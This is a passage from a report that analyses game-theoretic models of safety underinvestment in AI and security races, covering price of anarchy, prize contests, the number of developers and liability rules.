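This assumes that the developers know which of them will do the work. Grossklags and colleagues found no equilibrium with protection when identical users all change their choices at the same time. If nobody protects the network, every user starts to protect it, and then every user stops because one protector would be enough.

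In the baseline model, the developers can also reach an equilibrium by choosing their spending at random. Suppose that, for any amount s from 0 to ln L, the chance that none of a developer's rivals spends more than s is exp(s)/L. Each developer then has an expected cost of 1 + ln L whichever amount in this range it spends. No equilibrium can be worse, since a developer can always limit its cost to 1 + ln L by spending ln L. With random choices allowed, the price of anarchy is therefore N(1 + ln L)/(1 + ln(NL)).

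The three rules compare as follows at L = 100:

| How safety combines | Price of stability, N = 2 | Price of anarchy, N = 2 | Price of stability, N = 10 | Price of anarchy, N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| Weakest link | 1 | 17.8 | 1 | 17.8 |
| Best shot, one known provider | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| Best shot, random choices allowed | 1.05 | 1.78 | 1.85 | 7.09 |

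Real risks may combine several rules. Grossklags and colleagues give the example of two computers that exchange messages. Security follows the weakest-link rule until both computers are well protected. Attackers may then turn to the routes between them, where one safe route is enough.

### Spending the right amount in the wrong place

Selfish players can also cause a large loss by spending a fixed budget in the wrong places. *Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs* (Abdallah, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2020) studies several defenders who each protect part of a computer network. An attacker enters at one point and moves from system to system. Spending x on a connection lowers the attacker's chance of crossing it to exp(−x).

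If the defenders have a combined budget of B, equilibrium losses are at most exp(B) times optimal losses. This is because losses are highest when every attack succeeds, and even applying the whole budget against every attack would only divide those expected losses by exp(B). Unlike in the baseline model, the losses here don't include the budget itself.

A long enough chain of systems comes arbitrarily close to this limit. Almost all the value is in the first system, and the defenders have equal budgets. The best plan is to spend everything on the connection into the first system, since the attacker has to cross it to reach any of the others. In the bad equilibrium, each defender protects only the connection into its own system. As the chain gets longer, the first defender's share of the budget shrinks and the ratio approaches exp(B), which is about 148 for B = 5.

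Abdallah and colleagues designed this ratio for defenders who misjudge probabilities, overestimating small ones and underestimating large ones. They strictly prefer to spread protection along the attacker's path, so those further down the chain don't add to the protection of the first connection. Defenders who judge probabilities correctly care only about total spending along the path, so they don't mind where they put their own share. The bad equilibrium therefore still exists, but so does one in which everybody protects the first connection, which makes the price of stability 1.

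Misjudging probabilities can even help the group. In another of their examples, a defender that spends on connections a neighbor also depends on protects them both. When that defender is biased, it spreads its budget more widely, and the combined expected loss falls from 16.42 to 1.13.

### When players spend too much on protection

In the baseline model, selfish developers never spend more than the optimal total. In a network, some players may spend too much because others spend too little. *Network Security and Contagion* (Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2013) shows how this can happen when an infection starts with a random member of a network and spreads to its unprotected neighbors.

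A simplified version of their example has one agent at the center and four around it, each connected only to the center. Infection costs an agent 1, and full protection costs 0.3. If the center is unprotected, an outer agent's risk of infection is 0.4, so it buys protection. Once all four outer agents are protected, the center's risk is only 0.2, so it has no reason to buy protection. The total cost of this equilibrium is 1.4, of which 1.2 is spending on protection. Protecting only the center would reduce the total cost to 1.1.

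The arrangement with the lower total cost has more infections, 0.8 on average instead of 0.2, but the savings on protection outweigh the cost of the extra infections. It is also an equilibrium, so the price of stability is 1, while the price of anarchy is at least 1.27. In the original example, expected infections are 0.16 in equilibrium and 0.64 at the optimum. However, under the cost function printed in the working paper, the supposed equilibrium isn't one, because an outer agent would do better to lower its protection from 1 to about 0.45. The simplified version doesn't have this problem.

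Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that players always underinvest in a symmetric equilibrium, where they all hold equivalent positions and make the same choice. In networks without loops, equilibria have at least as many expected infections as the optimum if the cost of protection rises steeply enough. Players therefore overinvest only if they hold different positions or make different choices, or if protection diverts an attack to somebody else.

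Lou and Vorobeychik study such diversion in *Equilibrium Analysis of Multi-Defender Security Games*. In their simplest model, each defender has one target, and an attacker sees how well each target is protected and strikes the weakest. Each defender therefore wants to be slightly better protected than the rest. If a target is worth at least as much as its protection costs, they all end up fully protecting their targets. With ten targets that are each worth 2 and cost 1 to protect, the defenders spend 10 to prevent a single loss of 2, so the price of anarchy is 5. It grows in proportion to the number of defenders.

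In their more general model, the price of anarchy usually levels off as the number of defenders grows. It grows without limit only if a target that nobody attacks has a payoff of exactly zero. But the ratio again depends on the baseline for costs. If every target in the example also has a running cost of 1, the totals become 20 and 12, and the ratio falls from 5 to 1.67. As the number of defenders grows, the ratio approaches 2, although each additional defender still adds 1 to the avoidable cost. Some of their other results cover cases with no exact equilibrium, so they use approximate equilibria, in which a defender could gain slightly by switching.

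AI companies may also overinvest in some kinds of safety, because a developer that makes its model harder to misuse may send attackers to a rival's model. Tsoy (2026) finds another reason in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, which studies a market where competing firms pay one provider for access to a language model. The provider's safety training helps all the firms, while a firm's own training helps only that firm. A safer model lowers a firm's costs and lets it take sales from rivals, so the firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The provider may invest too little because its fees don't capture the full benefit.

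Tsoy restricts the analysis to smaller failures, such as toxic answers or bad advice, and excludes catastrophic risks. A firm can gain an advantage over its rivals by having fewer of these smaller failures, but not by preventing a catastrophe that would hit everyone.

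## How much does competing for a prize add?

Without a prize, the price of anarchy for two developers in the baseline model is only 1.05 if each would lose 100 in a catastrophe. A prize gives them a second reason to cut safety, because they can put whatever they save into getting ahead. Economists have studied prize contests since the 1960s, mostly as models of lobbying, and have found that contestants on average waste no more than the prize is worth. That limit no longer holds when the contestants also share the risk of a catastrophe.

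### From effort to a chance of winning

A contest success function gives each contestant's chance of winning for every combination of efforts. In the version that the economist Gordon Tullock proposed, contestant i spends xᵢ and wins with probability

xᵢʳ / (x₁ʳ + … + x_Nʳ)

The exponent r measures how decisive spending is. A contestant that spends twice as much as its only rival wins with probability 2/3 if r = 1 and 8/9 if r = 3. As r grows without limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the highest spender always wins.

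The logit version replaces xᵢʳ with exp(κxᵢ), where κ is the measure of decisiveness. The odds then depend on the difference between two contestants' efforts instead of their ratio. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that this affects whether both contestants can spend nothing in equilibrium. If neither spends anything under Tullock's version, either one can raise its chance of winning from one half to certainty by spending the smallest amount, so one of them will always start spending. Under the logit version, when efforts are equal, a little more effort raises a contestant's expected winnings by only κV/4 per unit, where V is the value of the prize. With V = 100 and κ = 0.04, this gain just equals the cost of the effort, and both contestants spend nothing in equilibrium.

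In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) use the logit version to model states that compete to develop a dangerous technology. They link decisiveness to how predictable the research is. Decisiveness is low if developers have to search widely for an approach that works, since a weaker competitor may get lucky, and high if the new technology is an iteration of an existing one.

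### How much of the prize contestants waste

Rent dissipation is the share of a prize's value that contestants use up in trying to win it. In a Tullock contest where each rival spends y, a contestant that spends x has an expected payoff of

V·xʳ / (xʳ + (N − 1)yʳ) − x

Setting the derivative to zero at x = y gives spending of rV(N − 1)/N² per contestant, or rV(N − 1)/N in total. With r = 1, two contestants together spend half the prize's value, and ten spend 90 percent of it.

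This formula holds only for r up to N/(N − 1), which is 2 for two contestants, 1.5 for three and 1.11 for ten. At that limit, total spending equals V and each contestant's expected payoff is zero. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) shows that the payoff stays at zero for any higher r. *The Solution to the Tullock Rent-Seeking Game When R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1993) shows that contestants above the limit randomize their spending, and that their expected total never exceeds the prize. The formula fails there because contestants following it would spend more than the prize in total, and each would do better to spend nothing. The 1993 paper compares its result with an earlier experiment by Millner and Pratt, in which pairs of subjects competed for 8 dollars with r = 3. The subjects spent 84 percent of the prize on average, while the formula would give 150 percent.

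Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, proved that expected total spending in an all-pay auction equals the value of the prize, V, for any number of contestants from two upwards. With two, each picks an amount between 0 and V, with all amounts equally likely, so each spends V/2 on average and together they spend V. Spending x wins with probability x/V, so the expected winnings equal the amount spent. In a particular contest, total spending can exceed the prize. Baye, Kovenock and De Vries, in *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests*, calculate that this happens half the time with two contestants, and 44 percent of the time as their number becomes very large.

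Unequal contestants waste less. If one values the prize at 100 and its only rival values it at 50, the equilibrium in *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) implies expected total spending of 37.5, because the weaker contestant gives up half the time and the stronger one can spend less. Contests with several battles in a row also use up less than the prize's full value, according to *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026), although the upper limit approaches that value as the minimum number of battles grows.

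In all these results, expected waste is at most the prize, V. This is the participation bound, and it holds for any contest success function. A contestant can always spend nothing and lose nothing, so its expected payoff in equilibrium is at least zero. The contestants' expected payoffs add up to V minus their total expected spending, so that spending cannot exceed V. The bound doesn't limit the ratio of optimal to equilibrium welfare, because the contestants are left with nothing when their expected spending equals V. The ratio for all-pay auctions can have a ceiling of 2 because welfare there includes the bids, as income for the auctioneer.

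### Staying out offers no protection

The participation bound depends on being able to quit safely, which a developer in an AI race can't do. Its expected loss in equilibrium is no greater than its loss from quitting, but the loss from quitting can be as large as the loss from the catastrophe itself.

Auction theorists have studied the same problem. In *Strategic nonparticipation*, Jehiel and Moldovanu (1996) describe buyers who do best to stay out of a sale even though it will still harm them. In *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, by Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, how much a buyer loses by staying out depends on who gets the object instead, and a seller can use this to extract payments even from buyers who don't get it.

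In Tan's model of the race to AGI, players can race at an expected loss because staying out doesn't protect them from the harm a rival's AGI may cause. Suppose deploying AGI costs 10 and has an even chance of going well. If it goes well, the player that deployed first gets the whole prize. If it goes badly, both players lose D. A player that expects its rival to deploy has an expected harm of D/2 whether or not it deploys first, so it prefers to deploy first whenever the prize is above 20. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only if the prize is above 20 + D. With D = 200, both players race for any prize between 20 and 220, although each expects to lose. For a prize of 100, their combined expected loss is 160.

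Tan calls this range the suicide region. A larger D extends it, because D raises the prize needed to make deployment worthwhile without affecting the decision to go first. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that does not strike stays safe. With the same numbers, a country in that standoff would strike first only for a prize above 220.

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) shows that even a small prize can lead to a large risk. In the model, developers choose how far to loosen the restrictions on their technology. Looser restrictions improve a developer's chances in a Tullock contest, but a catastrophe hits everyone if the loosest choice passes an unknown threshold. Suppose a catastrophe does 1 unit of harm to each of two developers, the prize is worth 0.1 units, and the risk rises in proportion to how loose the restrictions are. In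 the best equilibrium, the probability of a catastrophe is 6.7 percent if the contest's decisiveness parameter is 3, and 42 percent if it is 30. In the second case, the developers' combined expected harm is 0.83 units, more than eight times the prize. In an ordinary contest for the same prize, the developers would waste at most 0.1 units on average.

Polborn finds that if decisiveness is high enough, the only equilibrium is for everyone to drop all restrictions, however small the prize. That outcome is also an equilibrium at lower levels of decisiveness, as it is under the weakest-link rule.

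### The baseline model with a prize

Suppose the developers in the baseline model also compete for a prize worth V, and that safety spending lowers a developer's chance of winning. Developer i now wins with probability

pᵢ = exp(−κsᵢ) / (exp(−κs₁) + … + exp(−κs_N))

and wants to minimise

sᵢ + L·exp(−S) + V(1/N − pᵢ)

The last term compares a developer's share of the prize with an equal share. One developer's gain is the others' loss, so the term sums to zero over all developers. The social optimum is therefore the same as without a prize, with a total cost of 1 + ln(NL).

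When all developers spend the same amount on safety, a little more spending by one of them lowers its chance of winning at a rate of κ(N − 1)/N². Each developer then acts as if a unit of safety cost

m = 1 + κV(N − 1)/N²

instead of 1. It stops spending once a further unit would reduce its own expected harm by less than m. Total safety spending is ln(L/m) and the risk of a catastrophe is m/L, as long as m is below L. The price of anarchy is

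(Nm + ln(L/m)) / (1 + ln(NL))

This formula, also worked out here, holds for κ up to 1. Above that, a developer may gain from a large change in its spending even if no small change would help.

The table shows how a growing prize affects two developers with L = 100 and κ = 0.36. At this level of decisiveness, a developer that spends one unit less on safety than its rival raises its chance of winning from 50 to 59 percent.

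| Prize V | Perceived cost of safety m | Total safety spending | Risk | Total cost | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.61 | 1% | 6.61 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 3.96 | 1.9% | 7.76 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.30 | 10% | 22.30 | 3.54 |
| 300 | 28 | 1.27 | 28% | 57.27 | 9.09 |
| 1,100 | 100 | 0 | 100% | 200 | 31.8 |

A prize as large as the harm from a catastrophe raises the risk of catastrophe from 1 to 10 percent and the price of anarchy from 1.05 to about 3.5. At the optimum, the risk would be 0.5 percent. The developers spend 3 units less on safety than at the optimum and take on 19 units of expected harm.

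By the same proof as in the previous section, a prize raises the ceiling from N to Nm, which is 20 for V = 100. Once m reaches L, nobody spends anything on safety and the ratio stops rising at NL/(1 + ln(NL)), or about 32 in this example. With κ = 0.36, m reaches L when the prize is eleven times as large as one developer's loss from a catastrophe.

A worse catastrophe still makes the developers more careful if the prize stays the same. With V = 100, raising L from 100 to 1,000,000 lowers the price of anarchy from 3.5 to 2.0. But a more powerful technology may increase both the prize and the potential loss. If V and L both rise to 1,000,000, the risk remains at about 9 percent, compared with one in two million at the optimum. The price of anarchy is then about 11,600.

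Equal spending is the worst equilibrium in this model. The developers can also divide the spending unequally, which makes the race less close and weakens the incentive to cut safety. In the example with V = 100, one developer can do all the safety work and accept a 29 percent chance of winning. The total cost is then 19.3, so the price of stability is 3.07. Without a prize, the division of spending did not affect the total cost.

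Here, the loss stays bounded however decisive the race becomes. Any developer could give up on the prize and buy ln L units of safety on its own, which would cost it at most 1 + ln L + V/N, including its lost share of the prize. The total cost in equilibrium is therefore at most V + N(1 + ln L) for any value of κ. For V = 100, the price of anarchy is at most 17.7. This limit is a version of the participation bound with the cost of safety added, and it holds only because one developer's spending can protect everybody.

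Under the weakest-link rule, where the least careful developer determines the risk, no developer has that option. The worst equilibrium is the same as before, with no safety spending and a ratio of 17.8. But a prize of 100 makes the best equilibrium worse. The highest level of safety that the developers can sustain falls from ln L to ln(L/m), and the price of stability rises from 1 to 2.2. Each developer would now gain by breaking an agreement on the optimal level.

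The share of the loss attributed to the prize depends on which motive is removed first, the prize or each developer's disregard for the harm to the other. In the total-effort example with V = 100, the equilibrium cost exceeds the optimal cost by 16.0. Removing the prize first closes 98 percent of this gap. If each developer were first made to bear the harm to both, the total cost would fall from 22.3 to 13.0, and removing the prize would then close the remaining 42 percent of the gap. The motives reinforce each other because each developer weighs only part of the harm against a cost of safety that the prize has raised. Gan reports a similar dependence on order in a calibrated model, where removing the contest first also closes most of the gap.

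### The first formal model of an AI race

Later models of AI races often start from the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The project succeeds with probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise ends in disaster.

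A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity corresponds to the prize in the baseline model because it sets how much better winning is than losing. A smaller μ corresponds to greater decisiveness, because the teams then have similar capabilities and a small cut in safety can easily decide the race.

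The simplest case has two teams that don't know either team's capability. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s = es, so the expected gain is εes/μ. Against this, the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its chance of success is now lower by ε, an expected loss of ε/2. The two are equal at

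s = μ/(2e)

or the teams choose full safety if this is above 1. With μ = 0.5 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.25, and the probability of disaster is 75 percent. Halving enmity to 0.5 reduces it to 50 percent. Armstrong and colleagues also use the model to examine the effects of more teams and of better information about capabilities.

They don't calculate a price of anarchy, but it follows from their assumptions. All payoffs are proportional to the winner's safety level, so the optimum is full safety and the ratio of optimal to equilibrium welfare is 1/s. That ratio is 4 in the first example and 2 in the second, and it grows without limit as μ approaches zero. There is no loss at e = 0. The only drawback of safety in this model is a lower chance of winning, and a disaster is equally bad for every team, so teams that don't mind losing have no reason to take risks. The whole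 loss comes from the prize, whereas developers in the baseline model spend too little on safety even without one.

The assumption that only the winner's safety matters suits a danger that arises when somebody first switches on a finished system. It suits accidents during development less well, because a losing team could also cause them. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption. They also use the logit function to set each team's chance of winning, instead of assuming that the highest score always wins. They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. The risk also rises as the loser's safety choice matters more relative to the winner's, because each side then relies partly on the other's precautions.

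## Does the loss grow with the number of developers?

In some models of AI races, every additional developer makes a catastrophe more likely, while in others a race between two developers is more dangerous than a race among ten. The results differ mostly because the models hold different things fixed when a developer joins.

| Model | What stays the same when a developer joins | Effect on the risk of catastrophe |
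|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | How much teams can differ in capability; only the winner's safety matters | Rises, with one exception |
| Polborn | Each developer's loss from a catastrophe; the least careful developer sets the risk | Highest with two developers if the prize is small |
| Gan | The danger from the whole industry at a given speed | Rises |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | The industry's total resources | Rises |

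### A lower risk but a larger loss

In the baseline model with a prize, each developer acts as if a unit of safety cost m = 1 + κV(N − 1)/N². The part that comes from the prize is largest when there are two developers. A small cut in safety changes a developer's chance of winning most when that chance is one half. It changes it much less when the developer is one of many and will probably lose anyway. With L = 100, V = 100 and κ = 0.36, as in the previous section, the results are:

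| Developers | Perceived cost of safety m | Risk | Total cost, equilibrium | Total cost, optimum | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 10% | 22.3 | 6.3 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 9% | 29.4 | 6.7 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 6.8 | 6.8% | 36.5 | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 4.2 | 4.2% | 45.6 | 7.9 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 1.4 | 1.4% | 139.9 | 10.2 | 13.7 |

Ten developers run less than half the risk that two do, but their total cost is twice as high because a catastrophe would hit all ten. The optimal cost rises only a little, so the price of anarchy also rises.

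The developers' total expected harm is N·m, which equals

N + κV(N − 1)/N

The N term would remain without a prize, and it grows without limit. The rest comes from the prize and has the same form as total spending in a Tullock contest, with κ in place of r. This prize term is 18 for two developers, 32.4 for ten, and never more than 36. Most of the loss therefore comes from the prize in a small group and from shared harm in a very large one. With 100 developers, the price of anarchy would still be 10.2 if there were no prize.

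In these figures, each new developer brings its own potential loss of 100. That may suit a country that joins a race, but not a company that splits in two, since each half would have only about half as much to lose. Suppose instead that the developers' combined potential loss is always 200, so that two developers stand to lose 100 each and ten stand to lose 20 each. The risk is then N·m/200. It rises from 10 percent with two developers to 13.5 percent with three and 21 percent with ten, and the price of anarchy for ten is 7.0. As the number of developers grows, the prize still puts less pressure on each one, but each one's own reason to be careful shrinks faster.

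### When only the winner's safety counts

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability choose a safety level of μ/(2e), where μ is the range of capabilities and e is enmity. With n teams, the level is

s = μ/(en)

or full safety if this is above 1. A small cut in safety of ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, however many teams there are. Each team is less likely to be near the front when there are more of them, but the teams at the front are closer together, and the two effects cancel out. The expected cost of the cut does fall, because a team's lower safety only matters if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n.

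With μ = 0.5 and e = 1, the risk of disaster rises from 75 percent with two teams to 90 percent with five. The price of anarchy, which in this model is 1/s, where s is the safety level, rises from 4 to 10. Adding a team can also make a safe race risky. With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, two teams choose full safety, but three choose a safety level of two thirds, so the risk rises from zero to 33 percent.

More teams also increase the risk when everybody knows everyone's capabilities. The most capable team then wins, and it takes fewer precautions the closer the runner-up is. Its average lead is μ/(n + 1), which shrinks as teams join. For μ below e, the average risk of disaster is

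1 − μ/(e(n + 1))

With μ = 0.5 and e = 1, that is 83 percent for two teams and 92 percent for five. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) builds on this version of the model to study a pledge by developers to give away part of their profits.

The exception is when each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take the most risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. But at an enmity of 0.5, five teams are safer than two only if μ is above about 3.8, which means that capabilities can differ by almost four times the advantage a team would get from giving up safety entirely. The risk is then only about 5 percent or less. At μ = 1, the risk is 56 percent with two teams and 72 percent with five.

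### When the least careful developer sets the risk

Polborn reaches nearly the opposite conclusion with the model from the previous section, in which developers compete for a prize by loosening the restrictions on their technology. Here π is the value of the prize, α is the decisiveness of the contest, and every developer loses 1 in a catastrophe.

Suppose all N developers have chosen the same level, and one considers loosening its restrictions by another 1 percent. Its chance of winning the contest would rise by α(N − 1)/N² percentage points. The probability of avoiding a catastrophe would fall by ε percent, where ε is what Polborn calls the survival elasticity. In a catastrophe, the developer loses 1 and also its expected share of the prize, π/N. A necessary condition for an equilibrium at this level is therefore

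απ(N − 1)/(N(N + π)) ≤ ε

The left side is the pressure on each developer to loosen its restrictions. To find where it peaks, one can treat N as a continuous number and set the derivative to zero. This gives N² − 2N − π = 0, so the peak is at

N = 1 + √(1 + π)

The pressure peaks at close to 2 developers when the prize, π, is very small, at 3 when π = 3, and at 5 when π = 15. Among whole numbers, two developers face the most pressure if π is below 1, and two and three tie for the most if π equals 1.

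Polborn considers a prize (π) below 1 the normal case. At π = 1, a developer would accept a 50-50 gamble between winning the prize and a catastrophe. Almost nobody would accept that gamble if the catastrophe meant their own death, but a company that counts only its financial losses might. In Gan's baseline, for example, the prize is three times the value of the business that a lab loses in a catastrophe.

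In an ordinary externality problem, each player bears a smaller share of the harm as the group grows, so it becomes less careful. In Polborn's model, a catastrophe is just as bad for a developer when more rivals suffer it too, and loosening restrictions slightly is less likely to decide the contest when there are many rivals. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, the gain from cutting safety stays the same as the number of developers grows, while the expected harm from cutting it falls.

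Polborn's result also depends on all developers facing the same unknown threshold. If one developer can safely work at a certain level, ten can too, so additional developers add no danger of their own. If instead each developer's technology could independently cause a catastrophe, the condition for each developer's choice stays the same, but the separate risks add up. The following table, calculated for this report, compares the two cases for α = 1 and a risk that rises in proportion to how loose the restrictions are. For the shared threshold, it gives the risk in the safest equilibrium.

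| Developers | Shared threshold, π = 0.1 | Separate dangers, π = 0.1 | Shared threshold, π = 3 | Separate dangers, π = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 4.6% | 23% | 41% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 6.2% | 25% | 58% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 7.5% | 23% | 73% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 8.5% | 17% | 85% |

When each developer poses a separate danger, the risk rises with every additional developer, although each one eventually becomes more careful. Real risks are probably partly shared and partly separate. A hidden flaw in a training method may affect every lab that uses it, but each lab can also make its own mistakes.

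Even with a shared threshold, the total loss can grow while the risk falls. For π = 0.1, the developers' combined expected harm rises from 0.047 with two developers to 0.088 with ten.

A new developer may also value the prize more than the others do. Polborn shows that all developers end up with the same restrictions even if they value the prize differently, and that the one who values it most determines whether an equilibrium holds. If two developers value the prize at 0.1, adding a third with the same value lowers the risk under a shared threshold from 2.3 to 2.1 percent, while adding one that values it at 0.2 raises the risk to 4.0 percent.

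The condition for an equilibrium only rules out gains from small changes. In a more decisive contest with many rivals, a developer may still gain from a large change. With α = 3, π = 0.1 and ten developers, the condition allows a risk as low as 2.6 percent, but at that level a developer could gain by making its restrictions almost twice as loose. The safest true equilibrium has a risk of 3.4 percent, which is still well below the 6.7 percent for two developers.

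Adding developers leaves the worst equilibrium as risky as before. If all the others have dropped their restrictions, a developer cannot reduce the risk by keeping its own, whether it has one rival or nine. Additional developers can make the best equilibrium safer, however, which affects the price of stability. Polborn notes that if the developers chose one after another, only the safest equilibrium would remain.

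### How much danger does each developer add?

Gan calculates the effect of additional labs under two assumptions about danger. In the main version, the industry's total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs. When a fourth lab joins, each lab's contribution falls from a third of the total to a quarter. Each lab then has less influence on the overall risk and could take the prize from one more rival, so it races harder. In Gan's calibration, the risk rises from 53 percent with two labs to 75 percent with three.

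In the other version, each lab adds a fixed amount of danger at a given speed. The pressure from the prize has the same form as in Polborn's model, with π as the ratio of the prize to the value of a lab's business. At Gan's ratio of 3, this pressure peaks at three labs and is the same for five labs as for two. Each lab may therefore slow down as the industry grows beyond three. The total risk still rises in all of Gan's cases, which go from one lab to five, because more labs could cause a catastrophe. Gan found this increase numerically and doesn't claim it holds under all assumptions.

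### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

In Gan's model, each new lab brings its own computing power. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead divide a fixed pool of resources among more firms. Each firm splits its share between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. As the number of firms grows, more of the pool goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe once somebody builds it. This result applies more directly to mergers and break-ups than to a new company with its own money.

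Above the critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. According to Dziuda, in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), they do so because dropping out would not protect them. The same explanation applies to Tan's suicide region.

The baseline model has a similar threshold, although its developers don't share a fixed pool. With L = 100, V = 100 and κ = 0.36, the developers' total cost exceeds the value of the prize once there are more than 60 of them. They would then be better off as a group if nobody developed the technology.

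The number of firms also determines whether extra resources raise the risk of doom. If each firm has more to spend, AGI always arrives sooner on average. Above the critical market size, the extra resources also make doom more likely. When there are fewer firms, they can improve safety, according to the Harris School's account, because developers can spend more on both speed and safety. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the risk in an industry with many firms but increase it in one with few.

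In these models, a merger doesn't always help. In Polborn's model with a small prize, the safest equilibrium becomes slightly riskier if three developers merge into two. Only a merger that leaves a single developer removes the pressure to compete. Tsoy also found that competition gives developers an incentive to prevent smaller failures, which a merger could weaken.

Rivals outside the merger may respond as well. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* predicts that combining Western projects would reduce racing between them, but says the effect on the race with China is unclear. The United States might speed up or slow down, and China might speed up too.

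## Does it matter who bears the harm?

In the baseline model, adding developers always lowers the fraction of the harm that each developer bears itself (the internalised share). The model therefore cannot show whether the loss comes from the number of developers or from the share. A small variant, also worked out in this report, separates the two.

### When each system can fail on its own

Suppose each developer's system fails with probability exp(−s), where s is what that developer spends on safety. A failure costs the developer an amount A, for example in damages and lost customers. The total cost to everyone, including the developer, is D. The harms from several failures add up, and there is no prize.

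Each developer minimises s + A·exp(−s). For A of at least 1, it spends ln A and accepts a risk of 1/A. With all the harm counted, the cost per developer is D/A + ln A. At the social optimum, each developer spends ln D, and the cost is 1 + ln D. The price of anarchy is

(D/A + ln A) / (1 + ln D)

The proof that gave the baseline model a ceiling of N gives a ceiling of D/A here, which is 1 divided by the internalised share. For D = 1,000, the results are:

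| Developer's own loss A | Internalised share | Safety spending | Risk per system | Price of anarchy | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 6.91 | 0.1% | 1 | 1 |
| 500 | 50% | 6.21 | 0.2% | 1.04 | 2 |
| 100 | 10% | 4.61 | 1% | 1.85 | 10 |
| 10 | 1% | 2.30 | 10% | 12.9 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 | 100% | 126 | 1,000 |

The number of developers doesn't appear in the formula, so the ratio is the same for two developers as for two hundred, although two hundred lose a hundred times as much. Setting A = L and D = NL turns this formula into the one for the baseline model. For example, the ratio of 1.85 for A = 100 is also the baseline ratio for ten developers with L = 100, because each of them bears 100 of a total harm of 1,000. Without a prize, then, additional developers raise the price of anarchy in the baseline model only by lowering the internalised share.

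A developer that bears half the harm causes almost no efficiency loss, while one that bears 1 percent causes a large one. A developer's share is likely to be small for the worst accidents, since a company cannot lose more than it is worth. If A stays at 100 while D rises from 1,000 to 1,000,000, the price of anarchy rises from 1.85 to 675. If A instead stays at a tenth of D, the price of anarchy falls to 1.45. A worse catastrophe therefore lowers the price of anarchy only if the developers' own losses grow along with everyone else's.

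### Harm to the public

Now suppose that a catastrophe in the baseline model costs each of the N developers L, as before, and also costs the public E. The developers ignore E, so they still spend ln L in total and accept a risk of 1/L. The price of anarchy becomes

(N + E/L + ln L) / (1 + ln(NL + E))

With three developers and L = 100, the ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost is 1.13 if the public loses nothing (E = 0), 2.15 if E = 1,000, 10.5 if E = 10,000 and about 80 if E = 100,000. The ratio has no upper limit, because the equilibrium cost rises in proportion to E while the optimal cost rises only with the logarithm of E.

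An agreement among the developers would solve only part of this problem. If the three minimised their combined cost, they would spend ln 300 instead of ln 100. For E = 10,000, that would lower the ratio from 10.5 to 3.9 and close 69 percent of the gap between equilibrium and optimal cost. The rest of the gap is due to harm that falls on people outside the agreement.

Competition for a prize also causes greater losses when the public bears some of the harm. With V = 100 and κ = 0.36, as in the earlier examples, three developers run a risk of 9 percent instead of 1 percent. Including the public's losses raises the price of anarchy from 4.4 to 91. For each additional percentage point of risk, the developers lose 3 units, while the developers and the public together lose 103.

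### A catastrophe that deters nobody

In the models so far, a developer that would lose more in a catastrophe takes more care, unless it expects its rivals to cause one anyway. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, builds a whole model of the race to AGI on that exception. Let V be the prize, I the cost of deployment, p the chance that deployment goes well, and D each player's loss if it goes badly. If the loser of the race gets no part of the prize, the two players' expected payoffs are:

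- for the player that deploys first, pV − (1 − p)D − I
- for the other player, −(1 − p)D

The catastrophe cancels out of the difference, leaving pV − I. The suicide region, where players deploy at an expected loss, therefore covers values of V from I/p, the threshold for deploying first, to (I + (1 − p)D)/p.

In the earlier example, with I = 10, p = 1/2 and D = 200, the region runs from 20 to 220. A planner who wanted the best combined result for the two players would count D twice and deploy only for a prize above 420.

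Tan then adds a liability F that only the player that deploys has to pay, and only if deployment goes badly. This cost doesn't cancel, and the threshold for deploying rises to

(I + (1 − p)F) / p

It reaches the planner's threshold when F = 2D, or 400 in the example. Tan calls this the double liability rule. The deploying player then faces an additional liability equal to the harm to both players. If the public also lost E, the same calculation would give a liability of 2D + E.

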